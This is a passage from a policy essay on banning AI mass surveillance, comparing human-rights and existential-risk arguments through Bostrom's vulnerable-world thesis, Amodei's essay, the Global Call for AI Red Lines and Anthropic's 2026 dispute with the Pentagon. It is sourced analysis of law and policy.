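A broader ban would also limit the linking of databases. Electricity records reveal little about a person's politics until police combine them with other data, as they did in Xinjiang. The law could require separate agencies to hold such records, allow them to be combined only for a named person and under a court order, and prohibit any permanent platform that covers everyone. European data protection law restricts the reuse of data for new purposes, but none of the texts in the table sets a limit of this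 kind. Old records also need to be deleted, because a future ruler will inherit whatever earlier governments kept. The AI Act requires deletion when a judge refuses to authorise a face search, but this rule covers only a tiny part of what a state stores.

Limits on automated enforcement would keep people in a position to refuse orders. The AI Act forbids police to act against anyone solely on the output of a face recognition system. UNESCO calls more broadly for humans to make decisions, but compliance is voluntary. A stronger rule would require a named official to examine the evidence before the state detained someone, froze their account or restricted their travel.

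Such a rule would not slow mass repression much. If an official had to spend an hour on each of the 14.1 million suspects in the earlier example, about 7,000 officials working 2,000 hours a year could review them all in a year. As Xinjiang showed, human review is useful only if officials can say no without being punished.

A ban meant to prevent permanent dictatorship would have to cover intelligence agencies, at least when they analyse their own population. They could still watch foreign armies and named suspects. The ban would also protect judges, legislators, election officials and military officers from secret political monitoring, because a leader who can watch these people can find out who might stop him. No existing legal text gives them this special protection.

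Outside auditors would need access to an agency's logs, contracts and computers, and they should not owe their jobs to the head of government. The AI Act requires police to report live face recognition to regulators, but the reports leave out sensitive operational data, and intelligence agencies don't have to report at all. New Zealand comes closer to this, as its independent inspector of intelligence services planned a review of how those services use AI, according to IGIS's *Global AI frameworks and regulation*. Publishing such reviews every year would at least make it harder to expand a system unnoticed.

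The last element is a high barrier to repeal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed Article 5 of the AI Act only two years after the Act became law. It added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and sexual images made without consent, but the EU could use the same ordinary procedure to remove a ban. No single government can do this, since a change needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most member states. This requirement protects the Act against one aspiring dictator, but not against a general loss of interest in privacy.

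National laws are easier to weaken. Britain tightened its surveillance law in 2016 after Snowden's disclosures. Its spy agencies later lobbied to relax the limits on large personal datasets because they found the limits "burdensome" for training AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training*. Parliament loosened some of the limits in 2024. The pressure came from agencies that wanted to do their work more easily, not from a dictator. A constitutional rule would be harder to change. Montana adopted part of one in 2022, when voters amended the state constitution to protect electronic data and communications from unreasonable searches.

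### Would a dictator obey?

The strongest objection to a surveillance ban is that a dictator would ignore it. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, and its preventive detentions continued after the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Glukhin in 2023.

Secret software is also hard to inspect, because a server that reads private messages looks the same from outside as one that translates novels, and a government might not need many of them. Suppose a server with eight AI chips can read 50,000 tokens a second. At 10,000 tokens per person per day, the figure used earlier, about 23 servers could read the messages of 10 million people, and they would fit in one room. A country of a billion people would need about 2,300, still a small part of a large data centre.

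The supply of data is easier to detect. Agencies usually get messages from phone and internet companies, whose engineers may notice a new connection to a government building. Inspectors could check these connections and agencies' contracts without searching every computer. That works in a country with independent inspectors and a free press, but in a dictatorship the public would probably still have to wait for a leak.

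Supporters of a ban can reply that many dictatorships begin with an elected leader who gradually weakens the courts, the press and the opposition. If the country already has a linked database of the whole population, such a leader can use it on the first day in office. If a ban has kept such a database from being built, the leader must pass a new law or build it illegally, and either takes time and may warn opponents.

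In March 2025, about six weeks after the EU's bans took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. European law did not prevent this. Tens of thousands still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not take action against participants. That decision may have had more to do with the size of the crowd than with the AI Act.

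San Francisco is a more encouraging case. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had evaded the city's ban at least five times by asking other forces to run face searches. Five known searches in five years are far from mass surveillance, so the city's experience shows that a ban can restrain an ordinary police force. But San Francisco had functioning courts and a critical press throughout, so its experience does not show that a ban would stop a leader who had captured those institutions.

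A ban may also help officials who don't want to take part. An engineer who refuses to connect two databases has a better chance of keeping his job if the connection is illegal, and other officials may find it easier to join him if the law sets the same limit for all of them. The research on repression described earlier suggests that officials sometimes defy orders, but it doesn't show that surveillance bans make them more likely to. In Henan, punishing officials for misusing health codes did not clearly end the misuse. Legal grounds for refusal help most while courts will still uphold them, and they don't help at all once software has replaced the officials.

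One argument for a ban is that it can bind suppliers even when it can't bind the ruler. Intelligence agencies rely heavily on companies. Privacy International quotes the heads of the CIA and MI6 as saying in 2024 that their agencies "cannot do this alone", and reports that British intelligence uses Amazon to host data. Past American sales to Chinese police also support the argument. It is weaker for software, because agencies can download some models and a company can't take back a model that an agency already has. It still holds for cameras, chips, cloud services and maintenance.

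The AI Act prohibits selling systems for social scoring or for building face databases from scraped images, but for live face recognition it prohibits only use by police. The Act therefore does not stop a European company from selling live face recognition equipment, even to a foreign government that will use it in its own country. An export ban would do more against existing dictatorships than any rule about domestic police, though those governments could still buy from China.

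## Where the rights and safety arguments for a ban part

People who care about privacy and people who fear permanent dictatorship could both vote for a ban on AI mass surveillance. But their reasons differ, so in drafting the ban they would disagree about which systems it should cover, whether a great enough danger justifies an exception, which governments to restrain first, and what to do this year.

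### A right or a weighed loss

The rights camp thinks it is wrong for a state to watch people it has no reason to suspect, whatever the consequences. The European judges who ruled for Glukhin, the man with the cardboard figure on the Moscow metro, did not have to decide whether the cameras were keeping Putin in power. The safety camp weighs expected losses. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out, it can therefore place extremely high value on preventing an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't think one is likely.

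Suppose a city in a stable democracy installs live face recognition in its bus stations to find people with unpaid fines. The system scans 40,000 people a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, so police stop four innocent people a day, or about 1,460 a year. The elected council deletes the images within an hour and doesn't share them, and the system has no realistic effect on who governs the country.

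On the rights argument, the city shouldn't do this, because it checks the identity of 40,000 people a day for the sake of a few debts. More accurate software would not give it a reason to check them. Someone who cares only about permanent dictatorship has no obvious objection. They could say that each such system makes the next one easier to accept, and that adding even a one-in-a-billion chance of a regime that ruled eight billion people for a million years amounts to eight million expected years of life under dictatorship. But the cameras might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of catching someone about to release a deadly virus. Nobody can tell which probability is larger, so the calculation can't settle whether the city should use the cameras in its bus stations.

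In other cases, only the safety argument supports a ban. A security agency might read the messages of 2,000 suspects, each under a court's warrant, and then replace its 300 analysts with an AI system. The agency would watch nobody new, and fewer strangers would read the suspects' private messages, so a privacy campaigner would have little to oppose. Someone worried about lock-in would see a serious loss, because the analysts could have noticed if the warrants began to name opposition politicians, and could have refused to work or gone to a newspaper.

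The contrast is less sharp in law than in philosophy. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state interfere with privacy when this is necessary in a democratic society, so judges also weigh a particular intrusion against its particular purpose, though a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity would not normally justify the intrusion. Campaigners such as Amnesty want to prohibit some uses outright. But an absolute rule looks indefensible if breaking it would save billions of lives, and many philosophers who defend rights accept an exception for catastrophes of that size. With that exception, the rights argument also depends on probabilities, because someone has to decide how likely the catastrophe must be before the state may watch everyone.

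It also matters who makes that decision. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, calls on scholars to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic. The direct estimates of permanent dictatorship come from one economist and one careers organisation, which is a narrow basis for a law. People whose rights the state has violated can go to court without anyone first having to agree on the odds of a catastrophe.

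### When surveillance is the remedy

Some of the dangers that worry the safety camp seem to call for more surveillance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the best-known argument of this kind, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

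Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no institution can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

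In one of Bostrom's examples, people discover how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to use it and no punishment would deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Governments couldn't lock up the materials, because they are everywhere. Persuasion wouldn't help much either. Bostrom thinks halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since a few could be enough. The remaining option is to catch every one of them while they are still preparing.

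He illustrates what this might take with a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. He calculates that tags for everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total.

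That is roughly 250 times the 55 cents a year it would cost to have a language model read a person's messages, but the system would capture what message-reading misses. The tag would pick up conversations in a park, and encryption would offer no protection because the cameras would record everything people typed. A government with such a system would meet the first premise of the lock-in argument.

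Bostrom does not recommend the tags, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He says his hypothesis is a reason for stronger surveillance and world governance, but that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and he does not judge the overall balance. He writes that if a biological technology were so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens continuously, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". A commenter discussing *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that readers often miss this condition.

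Bostrom considers building a surveillance system before anyone finds a black ball and leaving it mostly unused, because a reliable system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. The system could need several independent bodies to consent before it operated, and show officials only the information they needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis, and that even a higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

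A ban written against lock-in would have to forbid exactly this kind of standby system.

Caplan warns that fear of catastrophe may itself lead to a totalitarian state. In a passage from his chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), he says a main lesson of totalitarian history is that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argues that countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. He finds it particularly scary that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government. A reader replied that asteroid watchers were asking only for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers. The distinction is fair, because the danger of a precaution depends on how much power it gives the people who run it. Caplan's warning therefore applies much more to the tags than to the telescopes. It also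 concerns exaggerated fears, and gives little guidance on how to respond to well-founded ones.

People who reason by expected loss have to compare the two dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tags would add one percentage point to the chance of permanent dictatorship, and that if a black ball exists they would lower the chance of devastation by 20 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the tags are worth having once the chance that a black ball exists is above 5 per cent. If devastation is only a tenth as bad, because humanity would probably recover, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. A member of the safety camp could go from opposing mass surveillance to demanding it because of one new estimate. Someone who thinks universal monitoring violates a right would need a much stronger reason to support it, and might not accept any.

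Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance might fail even as a safety measure, because totalitarian rule is one of the things that make people want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance that slid into totalitarianism could radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. He would prefer to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones, and to deradicalise people who might use them.

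A novel is weak evidence for this. The effect might also be small by Bostrom's reasoning. If halving the number of would-be destroyers hardly lowers the risk, doubling it should hardly raise it. Ćirković accepts that something like the panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky enough world. He disagrees about what works, so his argument doesn't rule out a panopticon in every case, which a rights campaigner wants to do.

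### Watching chips and laboratories

Much of the safety camp wants to monitor far less than the whole population. Bostrom himself ends with more modest measures against biological threats, such as tracking key equipment, monitoring scientists in laboratories, checking staff backgrounds and requiring suppliers to identify their customers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests international monitoring of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, to address the danger that a superintelligent AI suddenly causes a catastrophe.

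Inspecting data centres differs in kind from mass surveillance, and a ban on mass surveillance could still allow it. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns nothing about anyone's religion, friends or politics. The company also chose to enter a dangerous business and can leave it, as the operator of a nuclear power station can, whereas people forced to wear a surveillance tag have no such choice.

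The differences may not last. If a dangerous AI system needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve this number every year, it would need about 100 after ten years, which would fit in a rented office. To find every such system, inspectors would have to check small businesses and eventually people's homes. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, since they couldn't distinguish a forbidden system from a harmless one by counting chips, and checking could expose users' private data.

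Some safety measures at AI companies already fit a literal definition of mass surveillance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei mentions software that Anthropic uses to stop its AI from guiding people through the production of biological weapons over weeks or months. The software has to check the conversations of large numbers of people whom nobody suspects. If it blocks an answer and tells nobody, it is more like a restriction on access than surveillance. Keeping a file on each user and giving it to the police would be much closer to what the rights camp wants to ban. A useful test is whether the records could help a government find its political opponents, as a log of everyone's questions to a chatbot could and a count of chips could not.

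### Which governments to fear

In an essay published in January 2026, Amodei ranks the actors that might use AI to seize or keep power by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines advanced AI with autocracy and an existing surveillance state. Democracies that lead in AI come second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

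Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to break into almost any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so. The last ability is the most doubtful. Yang's research on Chinese censorship suggests that AI has trouble with opinions people have learned to hide, though Amodei has far more capable systems in mind.

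He thinks the most important single measure may be refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He supports supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of the United States and its democratic allies, partly so that they can weaken autocracies from the inside. But he says democracies should not use AI in ways that make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". Under this rule, he considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate", while he thinks autonomous weapons call for extreme care but not a ban.

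Amodei doubts that existing American law is enough. He writes that the government could probably record every public conversation, for example on street corners, without violating the Constitution. AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation to protect civil liberties, or perhaps a constitutional amendment. He then wants democracies to use their own restraint as a precedent for an international taboo, and he would treat some large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity.

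The rights camp could endorse nearly all of these limits, but it objects to arming democracies, and its objections predate the essay. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, which said in 2019 that people justify the urgency of "beating" China with a nationalist assumption that American AI would embody better values. They also quote Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the Polish authorities' use of the spyware Pegasus against civil society groups.

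Amodei concedes much of this. He says some democracies' safeguards are already eroding, and that AI could help governments bypass the rest because it takes so few people to operate. But he thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against an autocracy's drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. Critics who reject arming democracies need to answer this argument, and objecting to nationalism does not answer it.

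Limiting a ban to "domestic" surveillance is a bigger problem, because a rule that protects Americans from their own government does not protect Brazilians from it, even though both have the same human rights. The taboo Amodei proposes might cover foreign populations, but he does not say when ordinary foreign intelligence would become a crime against humanity. He also runs a company that supplies AI to intelligence agencies and would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. These interests do not make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

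Some safety advocates also have doubts about a contest with China. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that belief in an AI arms race could alone increase the danger, because developers may neglect safety and governments may fund autonomous weapons. Amodei acknowledges the conflict between building AI carefully and staying ahead. He hopes that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies a few extra years to build it carefully.

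People who agree on all these facts might still choose different targets. Amodei focuses on who could bring about the worst outcome. An American civil liberties lawyer is more likely to focus on organisations whose behaviour a lawsuit can change, which include ICE but not the Chinese Communist Party.

### Whose harm comes first

The catastrophe has already happened for Uyghurs held in detention camps, but AI safety advocates have sometimes spoken as if such harms were less important. Kasirzadeh recalls that in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to talk about the technology's dangers, told CNN that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he said were not "existentially serious".

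Expected-loss reasoning can permanently rank preventing dictatorship above stopping present abuses. A campaign group with the resources for only one project might have to choose between stopping a system that leads to 2,000 wrongful detentions a year and lowering the chance of permanent dictatorship by one in 100,000. If humanity has a million years left and all of that future counts, the second project prevents 80 billion expected years of life under dictatorship. The first would prevent 200,000 detentions even if the system would otherwise have run for a century. A group that always chose this way would never help the people wrongfully detained.

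The safety camp can reply that a permanent dictatorship would violate the rights of far more people, and that anyone who values rights should want as few violations as possible. But many defenders of rights reject adding up violations this way. They think the detainees have a claim on the government now, and that the number of people who may live later does not weaken it.

The difference in timing may be smaller than it looks. Amodei wrote that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be as little as one or two years away. If so, people alive today might spend the rest of their lives under the regime he fears. Both camps would then want a ban soon, though to protect different people.

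In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in First Monday, Gebru and Torres attack the outlook behind much of the safety camp's thinking. TESCREAL is an acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and has produced systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They say that supporters of this drive use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

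The history is a poor objection to the lock-in argument, because a warning about dictatorship can be correct wherever the ideas of the people giving it came from. The point about accountability is stronger. A company can campaign against a surveillance state that might exist in 2040 while supplying the agencies that watch people now. Gebru and Torres, like much of the safety camp, fear centralised power, but they see the companies trying to build AGI as one of its causes. They could support a surveillance ban and still refuse to campaign for it beside those companies.

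### Attempts to join the two arguments

One way to reconcile the rights and safety camps is to show that present harms make future catastrophes more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat existing AI surveillance as a risk factor because it raises the chance of a stable, repressive autocracy. They doubt that less democratic countries would keep to a treaty if even established democracies fall short of their own standards. They are also concerned about private companies, which can make monitoring acceptable that the law might not allow a government to carry out itself. More than 2,000 American police departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business.

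This gives someone worried about the far future a reason to care about today's police cameras. The two researchers do not estimate how much surveillance raises the chance of lasting autocracy, so their work doesn't show how strong that reason is. They also leave the first disagreement unresolved, because a violation with no effect on the future, like the one in the bus stations, still doesn't count under the safety argument.

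Kasirzadeh goes further, contrasting two kinds of AI catastrophe. Most writers on AI risk have imagined a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. On this view, separating social risks from existential ones is a mistake, and researchers should give both equal attention.

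Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has led people to censor themselves and distrust their governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and divided to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

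Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence for a collapse without recovery. She offers the scenario as a thought experiment and calls for computer simulations to test it.

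Her theory gives people in the safety camp a reason to oppose mass surveillance that is separate from lock-in. In her theory, surveillance leaves governments too weak to keep order, whereas lock-in involves a government too strong to remove. Evidence that surveillance destroys trust therefore supports her theory but has little bearing on lock-in. If surveillance did make states fragile, that would even count against the claim that it helps dictatorships last.

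In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a policy while still disagreeing about why it is right. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a past success.

Among other proposals, Stix and Maas suggest that both camps could support rules against opaque technologies that let authorities shape what people do and value, which would be very close to a surveillance ban. People concerned with the present would want the rules because such tools already manipulate people, while those concerned with the far future would want them because one generation might otherwise use the tools to fix its values for good. Stix and Maas also describe how scientists who opposed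 anti-missile defences agreed on concrete goals, built links with politicians and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By contrast, a public quarrel between leading figures in nanotechnology in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, and the community missed a chance to win political support for responsible development.

Stix and Maas acknowledge the method's weaknesses. An agreement of this kind may break down without warning, because nobody has worked out where the two sides' reasons diverge. It may also end a useful discussion too early. For example, the camps might settle on banning face recognition in the street because that is easy to agree on, and never discuss whether intelligence agencies may have AI read everyone's messages, which matters more to the lock-in argument. Stix and Maas are most worried about agreements on vague principles,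 which hide disagreements and produce no policy. UNESCO's rule against mass surveillance has this fault because it doesn't define the term.

### What would count as unity

If Stix and Maas are right, the rights and safety camps can usefully unite without sharing a reason, provided they want the same acts prohibited and will work together for that. They would only be relabelling if they changed their words but not their demands or their work. For example, a rights group might put "catastrophic risk" in the title of a campaign against face recognition that it was already running, or a safety group might add surveillance to its list of red lines and spend nothing on it.

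| Question | Sign of unity | Sign of relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| What does the ban forbid? | Both camps endorse the same list of acts | Both oppose "mass surveillance" but mean different things by it |
| What happens in an emergency? | They agree in advance who may allow what, and for how long | They leave the question out |
| Whom does the ban bind? | Democracies and their intelligence services as well as autocracies | Each camp exempts the governments or companies it trusts |
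| What does each side give up? | Each spends effort on clauses that matter mainly to the other | Each works only for what it wanted before |

The last question is the most revealing because signing a statement takes little effort. A safety group would show its commitment to the agreement by opposing the cameras in the bus stations, even though they pose no catastrophic risk. A rights group could do the same by defending the jobs of the 300 analysts, even though the AI system that replaced them would not intrude on anyone new.

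The two camps are likely to disagree most about emergencies. Suppose intelligence agencies learn of a plot to release an engineered virus and ask to have AI read an entire country's messages for 30 days. Some in the safety camp would agree at once, because preventing such an attack is one of their main aims, while some in the rights camp would refuse whatever the danger. A compromise might allow the search only with a judge's approval, for that one purpose, with a fixed end date and the deletion of everything unrelated to the plot. Both sides would dislike it, but if they hadn't settled the matter beforehand, they would have to argue about it during the crisis, when a government that wanted to keep the system running would have its best chance of doing so.

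## Evidence on whether the two camps act together

Since September 2025, the rights and safety camps have had two large opportunities to act together: an international campaign for red lines on AI, and a court fight over an AI company's refusal to help the Pentagon watch Americans. Both can show whether the camps want the same acts prohibited, and whether either camp works on issues that matter mainly to the other.

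### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety started it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and presented it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed.

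The text they signed doesn't mention surveillance. It lists "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers, alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. A ban on social scoring and mass surveillance appears only in the FAQ, as one of ten examples of possible red lines, and the organisers add that the campaign does not endorse any particular one. Signing therefore doesn't commit anyone to a position on surveillance, which may have made it easier for Chinese institutions such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to sign.

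Members of both camps signed the Call. The signatories include the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, as well as Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, and the Center for Digital Democracy, an American privacy group. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, signed as an individual. But several of the organisations best known for campaigning against AI surveillance did not sign, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, European Digital Rights and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They may have objected to the Call, or they may have been busy with their own campaigns.

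The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* deliberately leaves out the word "extinction". One of its organisers explained in an online discussion that most of the heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign a text centred on extinction. The Call instead warns about losing "meaningful human control", which the organisers regard as a step towards most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement, in which people support a policy without agreeing on why it is right. But the signatories haven't agreed on a policy either, so the Call also has the vagueness that Stix and Maas warn about.

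Surveillance was among the campaign's first examples, but it dropped out when later meetings made the list more specific. The organisers held six workshops in five countries with diplomats, researchers and campaigners. They report that the same six areas came up every time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Surveillance may well have come up at some of the workshops, since the organisers report only what came up at all of them. Government representatives also took part, and they had an obvious reason not to propose a ban that would restrict their own security services.

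The organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution on red lines or a group of ministers would open negotiations on a treaty. With less than a month left, a binding agreement by the deadline looked out of reach. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework over the following year. Talks on autonomous weapons, another of the Call's examples, have got further. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November to start drafting international rules but have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

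### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The disappearance of surveillance from the workshops' common list fits a familiar complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its current harms, or its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different risks.

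Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, they worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. A rights group that campaigns with a safety group therefore has little reason to fear that the public will stop caring about wrongful arrests.

The result is much weaker evidence about organisations. Someone answering a survey can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a rights group with 20 lawyers that assigns five of them to a treaty on red lines has five fewer to help people the police have wrongly arrested. Diplomatic meetings also have time for only so many subjects. Another limit is that participants read only a few headlines, which differs from hearing about a danger for years. The experiments show that concern for one kind of harm need not reduce concern for another, which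 makes cooperation easier, but they can't show that the two camps cooperate or share priorities.

They also tested talk of existential risk in general. A warning about an AI police state might distract people even less, because it describes both a present harm and a future catastrophe.

### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon dispute tested commitment more severely than the Global Call, because a company stood to lose a lot of money. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon for its AI model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to add the words "any lawful use"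 to AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. It called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). It set its other limit, on fully autonomous weapons, because it said AI is not yet reliable enough for them. Better technology might therefore remove its objection to the weapons, but its objection to surveillance was one of principle.

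The next day Hegseth told the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this label allows the government to exclude a company that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department ended its deals with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its computers and told its other contractors not to pass work to the company. The department had acted under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

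| Date in 2026 | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks the court to review the label |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the label during the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic and blocks the label permanently | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the other label by 2 to 1 |
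| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing by the full court |

In March, Lin rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied it due process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she saw no sign of a genuine fear of sabotage, because the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it a supply chain risk.

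The majority in Washington was instead concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On this view, a limit on military use of a model is a defect in the product. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

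Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

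Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for the mass surveillance of Americans. MeriTalk points out that Lin's ruling still lets the Pentagon choose a different supplier by lawful means. Even if Anthropic won everything it asked for, the Pentagon could buy a model from a company that imposed no limits. A supplier's refusal can delay a government and warn the public, but it stops surveillance only if the other suppliers also refuse.

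Anthropic's refusal is still better evidence of commitment than a signature on an open letter. The company says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, but taking a popular stand can also attract customers and recruits, so the net cost is hard to know.

### Who took Anthropic's side

Rights groups, AI researchers and many others supported Anthropic in court, but for different reasons. Some argued mainly about free speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups filed a joint brief accusing the Pentagon of violating the First Amendment (FIRE, EFF and others, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026; EFF, 2026). Someone could accept that argument and still favour mass surveillance, since it would equally protect a company that had criticised the Pentagon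 about something else.

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) made a privacy argument in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the brief attached to it. They argued that "any lawful use" offers little protection because government agencies can legally buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has bought location data from American smartphones, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. One company paid developers to put its tracking code in their apps, including Muslim prayer apps, and sold the resulting data to military customers.

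They add that the executive branch often decides in secret what the law allows. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. It reasoned that any record might become relevant one day. A government could similarly justify giving an AI system everyone's data on the grounds that the system might find a pattern in it.

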